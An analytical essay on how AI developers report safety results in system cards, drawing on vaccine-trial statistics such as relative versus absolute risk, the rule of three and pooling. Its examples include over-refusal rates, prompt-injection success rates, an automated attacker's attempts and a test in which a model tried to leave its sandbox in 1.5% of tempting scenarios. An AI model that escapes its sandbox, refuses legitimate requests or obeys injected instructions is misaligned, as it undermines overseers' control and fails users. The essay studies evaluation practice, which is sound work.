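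A relative figure also depends on which outcome the developer counts. Sonnet 5 gave 46% more harmful responses than Sonnet 4.6, but only 1.1% fewer harmless ones. Vaccine researchers calculate efficacy by comparing how many people fell ill rather than how many stayed well, and developers should likewise compare failures in system cards.

The one-point gap depends on the test in the way that Correia and Matias described, except that here the developer writes the test. If Anthropic had doubled the number of prompts by adding easy ones that both models always handle, the failure rates would have dropped to about 1.68% and 1.15% and the gap to 0.53 points, but Sonnet 5 would still have had 46% more failures. The ratio can change too. If Anthropic had instead added, for every hundred prompts, five so hard that both models always failed, the excess would have fallen from 46% to 15%.

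Comparing the two failure columns is the nearest thing in the card to a vaccine trial. The claude.ai system prompt is the intervention, and the same model without it is the control. By the formula for vaccine efficacy, the prompt's "efficacy" for Sonnet 5 is

$$1 - \frac{0.80}{3.35} \approx 76\%$$

The absolute reduction is 2.55 percentage points, or one failure prevented for every 39 harmful requests. The comparison has one advantage over a vaccine trial, because a developer can give the model the same request with and without the system prompt, while a volunteer gets either the vaccine or the placebo.

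However, efficacy ranges from 25% to 76% across the four models, so the stable relative reduction that Correia and Matias relied on does not hold here. A developer that measured 76% on one model could not assume a similar figure for the next. The models differ, and the wording of the system prompts may too.

The 76% also pools failures of every severity. Anthropic reports that the system prompt largely stopped Sonnet 5 from giving drug doses, which is a level 2 failure on the ladder for illegal drugs. If 300 of the 335 failures were mild and 35 severe, and all 255 failures the prompt prevented were mild, its efficacy would be 85% against mild failures and zero against severe ones. Anthropic's figures are compatible with that result, but also with the prompt having prevented every severe failure.

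### Over-refusal as the side effect

Most people who receive a vaccine in a trial would have stayed well without it, but they can still have side effects, so sponsors report side effects along with efficacy. Over-refusal similarly affects users whose requests were legitimate. The over-refusal rate rose for all four models with the claude.ai system prompt.

That rise can also sound trivial or alarming depending on whether it is reported as a ratio or a difference. *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* reports that, in people aged 12 to 39, inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining was 3.75 times as frequent in the three weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination, which amounted to only 6 extra cases per million doses. With the system prompt, Sonnet 5's over-refusal rate became 2.6 times as high, or 95 more refusals per 10,000 legitimate requests. Fable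 5's became 49 times as high, but it started so close to zero that this was only 48 more refusals per 10,000.

A developer could therefore announce that its safeguards prevent 76% of failures and add less than one percentage point to refusals. A critic could reply that refusals more than doubled while failures fell by 2.55 percentage points. Both statements are true, but each uses a relative measure for one column and an absolute measure for the other. Printing the same measures for both columns would prevent this mismatch.

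Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many requests of each kind the model receives, which Anthropic's tables do not cover. Suppose claude.ai receives 10,000 harmful requests like those in the test and 100,000 legitimate requests on the same sensitive subjects in one day. The system prompt would prevent 255 harmful responses and cause 950 extra refusals, nearly four for each harmful response prevented. With only 10,000 legitimate requests, it would cause 95 extra refusals. The severity of the harm also matters, since a developer might accept four extra refusals to prevent one set of bomb-making instructions but not to prevent one careless remark about cannabis.

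For that reason, each row of the table needs its own over-refusal rate, not just an overall rate at the foot. Each rate should be measured on legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones in that row. For a row on instructions for making drugs, these might be a chemistry student's questions about why a reaction is dangerous. Sonnet 5's increase in over-refusal compared with Sonnet 4.6 was concentrated in explosives, where the newer model was sometimes too cautious about safety procedures and regulation. The overall rate of 0.59% covers 16 policy areas, so it doesn't show where the increase occurred.

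Anthropic's separate child-safety results show how much a paired column can add. On single requests, the system prompt raised Sonnet 5's over-refusal rate from 0.63% to 1.35% without clearly changing its failure rate, which stayed at about 0.1% or below. The prompt did help in longer conversations.

### What each comparator can conceal

Relative and absolute reductions both need a baseline. In a vaccine trial, the baseline is the placebo group, but an AI developer has several to choose from and can pick the one that makes its model look best.

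Comparing with the previous model is the most common choice, but it can hide a slow decline. If each of five successive models failed 10% more often than the one before, every card would report a modest rise, but the fifth model would fail 61% more often than the original. It may also be unclear which model counts as the previous one. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 fails 46% more often than Sonnet 4.6, but 19% less often than Claude Mythos Preview, which failed on 4.14% of the requests.

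The same model without safeguards is closest to a placebo. Anthropic trains a "helpful-only" version of its models with the harmlessness safeguards removed, and uses it in some tests of dangerous capabilities. But a model can still fail often after a large reduction in failures. Safeguards that cut failures from 50% to 5% have an efficacy of 90%, yet the protected model still fails more often than Sonnet 5 does with no system prompt. For the same final failure rate, efficacy is also higher when the developer starts with a worse model.

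Test results can depend heavily on which safeguards the developer removes. In Anthropic's harmful-request tests, even the claude.ai results leave out additional safeguards that the company runs in production, so real users may see fewer failures. In CyberGym, a public test of hacking ability, Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of 1,507 known software flaws with safeguards off and none with the default safeguards on. Neither figure measures how well it would do if a determined user tried to get around the default safeguards.

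Comparing a model with its rivals would give customers the information they most want, and developers do this freely when they report capabilities. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the capability results include models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, even where Google's model loses, as on one coding test where it scores 58.7% and Sonnet 5 scores 63.2%. The safety results compare it only with Google's own earlier model. One reasonable argument for leaving rivals out is that developers have different rules about what a model should refuse, so on a test built on one company's rules, a rival could score badly for following its own. This argument is weakest for the most severe classes, because although rules on drug doses may well differ, every large developer forbids complete instructions for a nerve agent. Even in those classes, a model can score better than its rivals and still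 be unsafe if they all perform poorly.

A fixed threshold removes the need to choose a comparison model, but it can hide how well the model did. With a limit of 2%, failure rates of 1.9% and 0.1% both pass. The FDA published its 50% threshold for vaccine efficacy before the trial results came out, and sponsors then published the efficacy they measured, so anyone could see how far above the threshold a vaccine was. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash met the child-safety thresholds required for launch, but gives neither the thresholds nor the scores.

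### Google's changes without levels

Google calls its system cards model cards. In Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list, the newest card for a flagship model is Gemini 4 Argon's, updated on 13 October 2026. Google also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has more than 90 pages and covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. One section explains how Google evaluates the severity of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

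For everyday harmful content, the cards for Google's smaller and faster Flash models show its method. Google gives the change from an earlier model and no rate for either model. These are the July 2026 results for Gemini 3.6 Flash, in percentage points compared with Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Test | Change | Better direction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, text | −1.35 | Lower |
| Safety, multiple languages | −5.45 | Lower |
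| Safety, images | 0 | Lower |
| Tone of refusals | −3.31 | Higher |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.25 | Lower |

Google deserves credit for putting unjustified refusals beside the safety results and for marking the changes for the worse in red. But the reader can't work out how safe either model is. If the text score is the percentage of replies that break Google's rules, a fall of 1.35 points fits all of these cases:

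| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.70% | 1.35% | 50% |
| 30.00% | 28.65% | 4.5% |

The first would be a great success and the last a serious problem. Without the starting rate, readers cannot calculate the relative reduction, compare the model with another company's, or judge whether the reduction justified the extra refusals. Google also gives no margins of error, so the 0.25-point rise in refusals may be due to chance.

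A reported improvement does set a minimum for the older model's failure rate, because the newer model's rate cannot be below zero. In March 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* reported that the model's text safety score was 1.18 points better than its predecessor's. Four months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* reported an improvement of 8.14 points over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The older model must therefore have failed at least 8.14% of the later test. Customers who chose it in March could learn from its model card only that it had improved on its predecessor.

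Adding up the changes does not give the rate either. Google reported a fall for text of 3.1 points in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, 3.9 points in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* and 1.35 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The total is 8.35 points, but Google revised its tests during that time and warns that the latest results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

Reporting changes has an advantage because Google's graders are automatic, and false alarms can distort a level much more than a change. In the earlier example of a grader with a 1% false-positive rate, both published severe rates were far too high, but the rise between them was 0.09 points, close to the true rise of 0.10, because most of the false alarms cancel out. A developer with a poor grader may therefore know the change more accurately than the level. It could still publish both, along with the grader's error rates, because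 a reader who had only the change would not know that the severe rate had doubled.

Google does consider severity when it checks the results. Its staff reviewed the flagged content for Gemini 3.6 Flash and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google labelled a rise of 0.10 points in the text safety score "non-egregious", although its summary described the model as better than its predecessor on safety. Google is already sorting failures into two outcome classes. If it also defined "egregious" in writing and reported a count for each class, it would have the start of the proposed table.

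### The conditions behind a number

Even a failure rate printed in full means little until the reader knows how the developer obtained it. Anthropic and Google state different amounts beside their text results:

| Condition | Anthropic, Sonnet 5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 16 policy areas, number not given | Not given |
| Attempts allowed | Not given | Not given |
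| Languages | Seven, named but pooled | Separate multilingual result, languages not named |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Not given |
| Product or bare model | Both, in separate columns | Not given |

Google's August card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for its evaluation approach, and that card refers them to the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A reader who starts with the 3.7 Flash card therefore has to open three documents.

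The last of these conditions has the most visible effect on Anthropic's results. Sonnet 5 has the lowest failure rate of the four models tested on claude.ai, but the second highest of the six tested without a system prompt. A company that builds its own product on the model without a system prompt and quotes the claude.ai figure would understate its failure rate by a factor of four.

The number of attempts could matter even more. If Sonnet 5's 3.35% is the failure rate for one attempt, a user who tries each request ten times might succeed with anything from 3.35% of them, if the model always fails on the same requests, to about 29%, if every request has the same 3.35% chance each time. Pooling languages hides a similar range. If the seven languages have equal numbers of prompts, an overall rate of 3.35% could mean 3.35% in each, or about 23% in one and none in the other six.

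The number of prompts determines how rare a failure the test can detect. Anthropic doesn't report it, but readers can estimate the number of responses from the margins of error. If these are ordinary 95% intervals and every response counts as independent, a margin of 0.15 percentage points at Sonnet 5's failure rate implies about 55,000 responses. The same calculation for Fable 5 gives about 26,000. The difference makes sense, because Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons before it answers, and Fable 5 only with it. But readers can't tell from the margins whether the 55,000 responses came from as many different prompts or from a few thousand that Anthropic translated and repeated.

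## Reporting rare severe outcomes

The number of responses in a test matters most when reporting severe harm. A model may have hundreds of minor failures but only one severe failure, or none, and a percentage based on so few events can be almost meaningless. The same problem in vaccine trials led several prominent doctors to publish tables in early 2021 that overstated what the trials had found.

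### One case against three

The FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*, prepared for the agency's outside advisers in December 2020, gives two main results for severe disease. Counting from the first dose, there was 1 severe case in the vaccine group and 9 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 88.9% (95% confidence interval 20.1% to 99.7%). Counting from seven days after the second dose, as the headline efficacy figure of 95% does, there was 1 severe case in the vaccine group and 3 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 66.4% (95% confidence interval −124.8% to 96.3%).

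A negative efficacy means that vaccinated people had the higher risk. The second result was therefore compatible with anything from almost complete protection to more than double the risk of severe disease. The FDA reported that it did not meet the trial's criterion for success.

The one vaccinated patient classed as severe had a blood oxygen saturation of 93%, the highest reading that the case definition accepts, and never went to hospital. A reading of 94% would have excluded this patient and raised the efficacy from 66% to 100%. Two of the three placebo patients needed hospital treatment. The FDA concluded that the cases suggested protection against severe disease but were too few to support a much stronger claim.

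### The counts behind "100%"

Moderna's 0 severe cases against 30 give an efficacy of 100%. AstraZeneca's trial also gave 100%, from no cases against one.

A short calculation shows how different these results are. Suppose that the two groups are the same size and the vaccine's true efficacy is *e*. For each case in the placebo group, we would expect 1 − *e* cases in the vaccine group, so the chance that any one case falls in the placebo group is 1/(2 − *e*). The chance that all *m* cases do is that fraction multiplied by itself *m* times. The lower end of the 95% interval is the efficacy at which this chance drops to 2.5%:

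$$\left(\frac{1}{2-e}\right)^m = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 2 - 40^{1/m}$$

All of these results give an efficacy of 100%:

| Trial and outcome | Vaccine group | Placebo group | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna, severe disease | 0 | 30 | 87% |
| AstraZeneca, hospital admission | 0 | 8 | 41% |
| Johnson & Johnson, hospital admission | 0 | 5 | −9% |
| Pfizer-BioNTech, severe disease between doses | 0 | 4 | −51% |
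| AstraZeneca, severe disease | 0 | 1 | −3,800% |

Moderna's 100% efficacy against severe disease is strong evidence of protection, while AstraZeneca's 100% is hardly any evidence. Albers and colleagues, who use a more cautious method, still put the lower bound for Moderna at 73%.

Trials can also differ in the outcome they count. The trial of the Russian vaccine Sputnik V reported no cases in the vaccine group and 20 in the placebo group, but Albers and colleagues note that it counted moderate and severe cases together.

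Readers may rank vaccines in the wrong order if they see efficacy against severe disease without the number of severe cases. One review, *Efficacy and safety of four COVID-19 vaccines in preventing SARS-CoV-2 infection*, gives an efficacy against severe disease of 88.9% for Pfizer-BioNTech and 100% for Moderna, AstraZeneca and Sputnik V. Pfizer-BioNTech ranks last on this measure, but its figure is based on ten severe cases, while AstraZeneca's is based on one.

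### The comparison tables of early 2021

*The Differences Between the Vaccines Matter* (Bastian, 2021), an article in *The Atlantic*, traced a popular claim about the Covid-19 vaccines to tables that three doctors had posted on Twitter. Monica Gandhi, an infectious-disease specialist, listed results for six vaccines, with 100% in every cell of a bright yellow column for protection against hospitalisation and death. Ashish Jha, dean of public health at Brown University, posted a grid of zeros for hospitalisations and deaths. Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, posted another column of 100s. Twitter users shared the three posts about 15,000 times, and former members of President Biden's Covid-19 advisory board linked to Gandhi's table in *USA Today*.

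Bastian thought all the vaccines were very good, but objected that the trials could not support these columns. Only two of the six, AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's, had planned to measure hospitalisation and reported the result. For the others, people had assumed there were no hospital cases because none were mentioned. Nor could they use severe disease as a substitute for hospitalisation. In Johnson & Johnson's placebo group, 34 people had severe disease but only 5 went to hospital, while in AstraZeneca's control group, 1 person had severe disease and 8 went to hospital.

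The zeros were also provisional. The FDA had mentioned a vaccinated participant in Moderna's trial who went to hospital with apparently severe Covid-19 two months after the second dose. Moderna's investigators had not finished assessing the case, so the published results did not include it. In May 2021 Golob and colleagues still wrote that no vaccinated participant in the Moderna or Pfizer-BioNTech trial had needed hospital treatment for Covid-19.

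The Pfizer-BioNTech trial provided even less evidence about deaths. Albers and colleagues found no Covid-19 deaths in either group, so the vaccine's efficacy against death can't be calculated from the trial because the formula would divide zero by zero.

The case for a simple message was practical. Vaccines were scarce, the virus was spreading quickly, and someone who turned down Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to wait for Pfizer's had no protection in the meantime. The *USA Today* article, which Hot Air (2021) quoted at length, called waiting for a more effective vaccine the worst thing a person could do and said the purpose of vaccination is to prevent severe disease and death, not sniffles. When Bastian put her criticisms to Jha, he stood by his post and compared quibbling over such rare events to counting angels on the head of a pin.

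The journalist David Leonhardt, quoted in a Hot Air post (2021), compared Covid-19 deaths among vaccinated trial participants with those among American adults. None of the roughly 75,000 people who had received one of five vaccines in a trial had died of the disease, while it had killed about 150 of every 75,000 American adults. Pooling trials is sensible when numbers are small, but American adults as a whole are a poor comparison group. The national figure covers about a year and includes people in nursing homes, while the trials followed mostly healthy volunteers for a few months.

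The trials' own placebo groups make a fairer comparison. By Albers and colleagues' counts, 7 of about 71,000 people in the placebo groups of the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca trials died of Covid-19. None of a similar number in the vaccine groups did. If the four vaccines work equally well, the lower end of the interval for efficacy against death is about 31%. This is evidence that the vaccines prevent deaths, but it is much weaker than zero deaths against 150.

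Later evidence mostly supported the advice to take any vaccine, but not the 100% efficacy figures. Israeli researchers compared about 600,000 people who had received both Pfizer-BioNTech doses with 600,000 similar unvaccinated people, and found 87% effectiveness against hospitalisation. With longer follow-up, Moderna's trial had 2 severe cases in the vaccine group and 106 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 98.2%, according to *A Comprehensive Review on the Current Vaccines and Their Efficacies*. *Efficacy and Effectiveness of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines* pooled randomised trials and found that the odds of severe disease after two doses were 86% lower in vaccinated people, with an interval from 25% to 97%.

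Scottish data show how many severe cases can occur among vaccinated people even when a trial recorded none. *COVID-19 hospital admissions and deaths after BNT162b2 and ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccinations* counted severe outcomes from 14 days after a first dose, finding 593 among about 841,000 people who received Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine and 603 among about 1.73 million who received AstraZeneca's. Between the ages of 65 and 79, both groups had 3.3 severe outcomes per 1,000 person-years, and the rates for younger adults were nearly equal too. Over 80, the rate was six times as high in the Pfizer-BioNTech group, probably because of differences in who received each vaccine and when.

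However, a study reported by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health found that Moderna's vaccine had a slightly lower risk of hospitalisation and death than Pfizer-BioNTech's over 24 weeks of follow-up. The researchers still strongly recommended either one. A difference of that size should not have affected anyone's decision in February 2021, when most people had to take what was available. By June, supplies in the United States were plentiful, and an NEJM blog post (2021) raised the question of whether the official advice on choosing a vaccine still held.

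Bastian worried that people who believed they had complete protection would take more risks than people who believed they had 85%, and would lose trust in experts when vaccinated people fell ill. It is hard to establish whether either happened on any scale. But the tables are direct evidence against a simple version of the proposal for system cards. They had a separate column for the most severe outcomes, as the proposal would require, and that column misled readers more than the columns for ordinary illness did. Printing "0 against 5" in Johnson & Johnson's cell would have prevented much of the misunderstanding.

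### The rule of three

Most model tests have no control group, so it is easier to calculate what a result of zero rules out. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that it gets through *n* independent requests without failing is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance is 5%:

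$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It gives a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A developer can match the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, like those in the vaccine table, by replacing the 3 with 3.7.

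A test of 100 conversations without a failure excludes only failure rates above 3%, and 1,000 prompts without a failure exclude only rates above 0.3%. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Anthropic advises including enough cases at each severity level, and a developer can calculate how many that is once it has decided how rare a failure it needs to detect.

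Anthropic (2026) published a result of this kind on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce 10,000 harmful replies.

The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has several clean results on child safety. Three other models in that comparison, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, responded harmlessly to 100% of single harmful requests. Anthropic prints no margin of error beside these scores, although Sonnet 5's own 99.95% has a margin of 0.05 points. The likely reason is the standard formula for a margin, where *r* is the failure rate:

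$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

When *r* is zero, the margin is also zero, regardless of how many prompts the test had. The formula also fails when *r* is small. Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.88% with a margin of 0.15 points, which puts the top of its range at 100.03%, above the maximum possible score.

That margin implies about 2,000 responses. If Fable 5 answered the same number, its 100% score rules out only failure rates above 0.15%. Mythos Preview's rate was 0.12%, from two or three failures, so the test can't show that Fable 5 is any safer. The perfect scores also apply only to single requests. In longer conversations about child safety, without a system prompt, Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 88% of cases, the same as Sonnet 5. Anthropic's experts found that most of the problems in Sonnet 5's conversations fell short of ideal behaviour rather than being actively harmful,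 another distinction the percentage doesn't show.

### Two successes in 2,800 attempts

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, but in many tests they are not. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, while the model operated a computer by clicking and typing. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded once in each of two scenarios. Anthropic reports both the counts and the rate, 0.07%.

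If all 2,800 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for Fable 5.1's success rate would run from about 0.01% to 0.26%. Claude Opus 5 had five successes in the same test, compared with two for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says this difference can't be distinguished from noise, and the arithmetic supports that. If the two models were equally vulnerable, seven successes would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 2 about 45% of the time. Fable 5.1's rate was also 0.07% with extra safeguards switched on. The safeguards may have made no difference to these attacks, or there may have been too few successes to detect their effect.

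But 200 attempts at one scenario are a bit like 200 questions to the same person. If something about the scenario makes the model cautious, most of the attempts will fail together, and the last hundred will add little to the first. Survey statisticians handle this by converting the total into an effective number of independent attempts:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of attempts per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike attempts at the same scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Two successes are too few to estimate *ρ* well, but even a *ρ* of 0.01 makes the 2,800 attempts worth only about 940 independent ones, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide. If *ρ* is 0.1, they are worth about 134, whereas the same number of attempts spread over 280 scenarios would be worth about 1,470. Adding scenarios therefore usually helps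 far more than adding attempts.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that attacks always succeed in 1 in 14 of the situations that arise in real use and never succeed in the rest, so that 7% succeed overall. A developer that picks 14 scenarios at random has about a 35% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones, and would then see no successes in 2,800 attempts. If it treated those attempts as independent, it would conclude that the rate was below about 0.11%. Applying the rule of three to the 14 scenarios instead gives a much looser bound of 21%, which is correct here because the true rate is below it.

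When a developer repeats or translates its prompts, readers need the number of distinct requests as well as the total to judge how the model will handle a new request. Repeats help measure how consistently it handles the same one. Anthropic, for example, tested Haiku 5.5 on 61 harmful coding requests, ten times each, and in another test an attacker made 200 attempts at each of 54 scenarios.

### Filling a sparse row

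A developer should print the counts whatever else it does, because they take up almost no space and readers can calculate the rest. For three of the results above, the cells might look like this:

| Test | Percentage alone | Cell with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, harmful election requests | 100% harmless | 0 failures in 300 requests; rate could be up to 1% |
| Fable 5.1, attacks during computer use | 0.07% successful | 2 successes in 2,800 attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios |
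| Pfizer-BioNTech, severe disease after two doses | 66% efficacy | 1 case against 3; interval −125% to 96% |

A developer can also enlarge the test for that row by writing more prompts whenever it likes. Vaccine sponsors had to wait for more people to fall ill, and Pfizer told the FDA's advisers that further follow-up would add data on severe disease. Most of the added work for a developer is in the grading, since a grader that wrongly flags 1% of outputs would send experts about 300 false alarms from 30,000 responses. Comparing two models takes many more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000, a developer would need about 235,000 independent prompts for each model.

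Deliberately searching for severe failures takes less effort than sampling ordinary harmful requests, because experts or automated attackers can concentrate on the requests most likely to produce one. A single success proves that a severe output is possible. The developer should report these results in a separate column, because they depend on the attackers' effort and skill and don't measure how often ordinary harmful requests produce severe outputs. The developer should also state the number of attempts and who or what made them.

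Anthropic's test of whether Claude Opus 5.5 tries to leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works, is a search of this kind. Another Claude model built scenarios to tempt it to leave, and Opus 5.5 tried in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts as low severity because the model only read things behind a weak barrier, stopped at stronger ones and reported what it had done. The severity rating makes the 1.5% far more informative, but the summary on the Transparency Hub doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't use it to estimate how common high-severity escapes might still be.

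Extrapolation is more speculative. The developer estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a severe output, either by running it many times or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to possible replies. It then measures how the highest of these estimates changes as the set of prompts grows. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a severe output, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If that trend continues, the worst of a million prompts would have a 1 in 100 chance. A developer could estimate this before release without ever seeing a severe output. But the trend may not continue, particularly if users make a kind of request that the test set lacks, so the card should label the figure as a forecast and give the observed counts beside it.

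A system card should sometimes report "not enough data", but it should also print the counts. Among participants in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial who identified as multiracial, one in the vaccine group and one in the placebo group caught Covid-19. The calculated efficacy was 10.4%, with an interval from about −6,935% to 98.9%. The FDA wrote that there were too few cases to interpret, but still printed the counts. Without the counts, a developer could use "not enough data" to hide two severe failures in 50 prompts.

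Researchers can act on severe events even when there are too few to estimate a rate. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, a separate team monitored severe Covid-19 cases as they arrived, in case the vaccine made the disease worse. The stopping rule applied if the probability of the cases splitting at least as unfavourably to the vaccine by chance was 5% or less, and an alert applied if it was below 11%. Four severe cases in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group would have raised the alert, and a fifth in the vaccine group would have met the stopping rule.

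## Deciding whether to publish a total

Once every row has its counts, the developer can also add them up and publish a headline score, one number that covers all the outcome classes. Suppose that two models each answer the same 10,000 harmful requests:

| | Minor failures | Severe failures | Harmless response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Model B | 200 | 50 | 97.5% |

Model B has the better headline score, although only B produced severe outputs. The half-point gap is statistically significant by the usual standard, and a larger test would only make readers more confident that B is the safer model.

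### Two vaccine averages

AstraZeneca's first published efficacy figure, 70.4%, was an average of two dosing regimens. Voysey and colleagues gave the breakdown in *The Lancet* in December 2020:

| Regimen | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, control group | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full doses | 27 of 4,440 | 71 of 4,455 | 62.1% (41.0–75.7) |
| Half dose, then full dose | 3 of 1,367 | 30 of 1,374 | 90.0% (67.4–97.0) |
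| Both | 30 of 5,807 | 101 of 5,829 | 70.4% (54.8–80.6) |

The 70.4% average matched neither regimen's estimated efficacy. It depended on how the volunteers were split between the two parts of the trial, with about three quarters in the full-dose part. With equal numbers in each part, the same risks would have given an average of about 78%.

The separate rows didn't settle which regimen was better, though. Everyone in the half-dose group was 55 or under and lived in the United Kingdom, and many of them waited longer for the second dose. The same team later found higher efficacy with a longer gap between doses, so the gap may explain some of the difference between the regimens. Readers couldn't see this question from the average alone, and it didn't arise in AstraZeneca's later US trial, which tested a single regimen.

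Pooling had worse consequences for Dengvaxia, Sanofi Pasteur's vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease. In 2015, pooled trial results showed about 81% efficacy against hospital admission in participants aged 9 and over. Younger children had shown signs of increased risk, so regulators generally licensed the vaccine only from the age of 9.

Sridhar and colleagues (2018), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, divided the participants by whether they had ever had dengue before vaccination. Most had given no blood sample at the start, so the researchers had to infer this largely from later samples. These are the estimated shares of participants aged 2 to 16 who went to hospital with dengue within five years:

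| Before vaccination | Vaccine group | Control group | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected | 3.06% | 1.87% | 1.75 (1.14–2.70) |
| Previously infected | 0.75% | 2.47% | 0.32 (0.23–0.45) |

A hazard ratio above 1 means that vaccinated participants had a higher risk than unvaccinated ones. The vaccine probably raised the risk for people who had never been infected because it seems to act like a first dengue infection, and a second infection is often worse than the first. At these rates, a pooled result would favour the vaccine unless more than about 59% of participants had never been infected.

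The Philippines had begun vaccinating schoolchildren in April 2016 without testing them for past infection. More than 800,000 had received at least one dose by November 2017, when Sanofi announced the new analysis. The government suspended the programme within days and later withdrew the vaccine's licence, and prosecutors charged several officials. In surveys by Larson and colleagues, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018.

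The programme may still have prevented far more illness than it caused. Among never-infected participants aged 9 to 16, the five-year rates of hospital admission were 1.57% with the vaccine and 1.09% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among previously infected participants of that age, the rates were 0.38% with the vaccine and 1.88% without it. If 10% of 800,000 vaccinated children had never had dengue, these rates imply about 380 extra admissions among them and 10,800 fewer among the rest. The pooled result was a reasonable guide to the programme as a whole, but not to the risk for a particular child. A blood test could have identified many of the children at risk, and in 2018 the World Health Organization recommended testing before vaccination.

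### Averages in system cards

Claude Sonnet 5's harmless response rate on single requests pools 16 policy areas. The rate is one percentage point lower than Sonnet 4.6's, mainly because of the illegal substances area. If that area supplied one sixteenth of the prompts and accounted for the whole drop, its failure rate rose by about 17 percentage points.

Longer conversations are a separate test, which Anthropic reports by area. These are the shares of conversations in which each model behaved appropriately throughout:

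| Area and condition | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | 63% (±10) | 74% (±9) |
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 90% (±6) | 82% (±8) |
| Child safety, no system prompt | 88% (±3) | 92% (±3) |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 96% (±2) | 85% (±4) |

Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly to 98.80% of single requests about suicide and self-harm when it had no system prompt. Someone who read only the single-turn results would not expect the 63%.

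Sonnet 5 scores lower than its predecessor in both areas without the system prompt and higher in both with it. Only its child-safety gain on claude.ai is clearly larger than the margins of error. Averaging the two conditions would hide the reversal, which matters to a company deciding whether to write its own system prompt.

Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas, which have different grading rubrics. Averaging the scores raises the same problem, since a point in one area may not mean the same as a point in another. An average over all conversations would also depend on how many Anthropic ran in each area. If the conversations were independent, the margins of error imply about 90 conversations on suicide and self-harm and 450 on child safety. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 would score about 84% if every conversation counted equally, but 75.5% if every area did.

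Even the score for one area combines different behaviours. Anthropic's experts found that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 5 offered crisis resources sooner than Sonnet 4.6, but it acted less consistently on an earlier sign of distress when the user returned to a risky subject. A reader can't see either change in the score's drop from 74% to 63%.

The range can be much wider in tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. An attacker with 15 attempts has a 7.1% chance of succeeding against Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic, compared with 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. The 7.1% combines three kinds of work:

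| Haiku 5.5's task | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.2% |
| Using software tools | 4.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 24.4% |

A company that uses the model only for coding faces a risk far below 7.1%, while one that has it click through websites faces more than three times that figure. If the total is a weighted average, screen use makes up between 15% and 29% of the weight. Few customers are likely to divide their work the same way.

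The total also makes it hard to compare Haiku 5.5 with rival models. The same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covers three models from other developers, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, but nobody tested them on operating a screen. Without that part, Haiku 5.5's average would be at most 4.0%.

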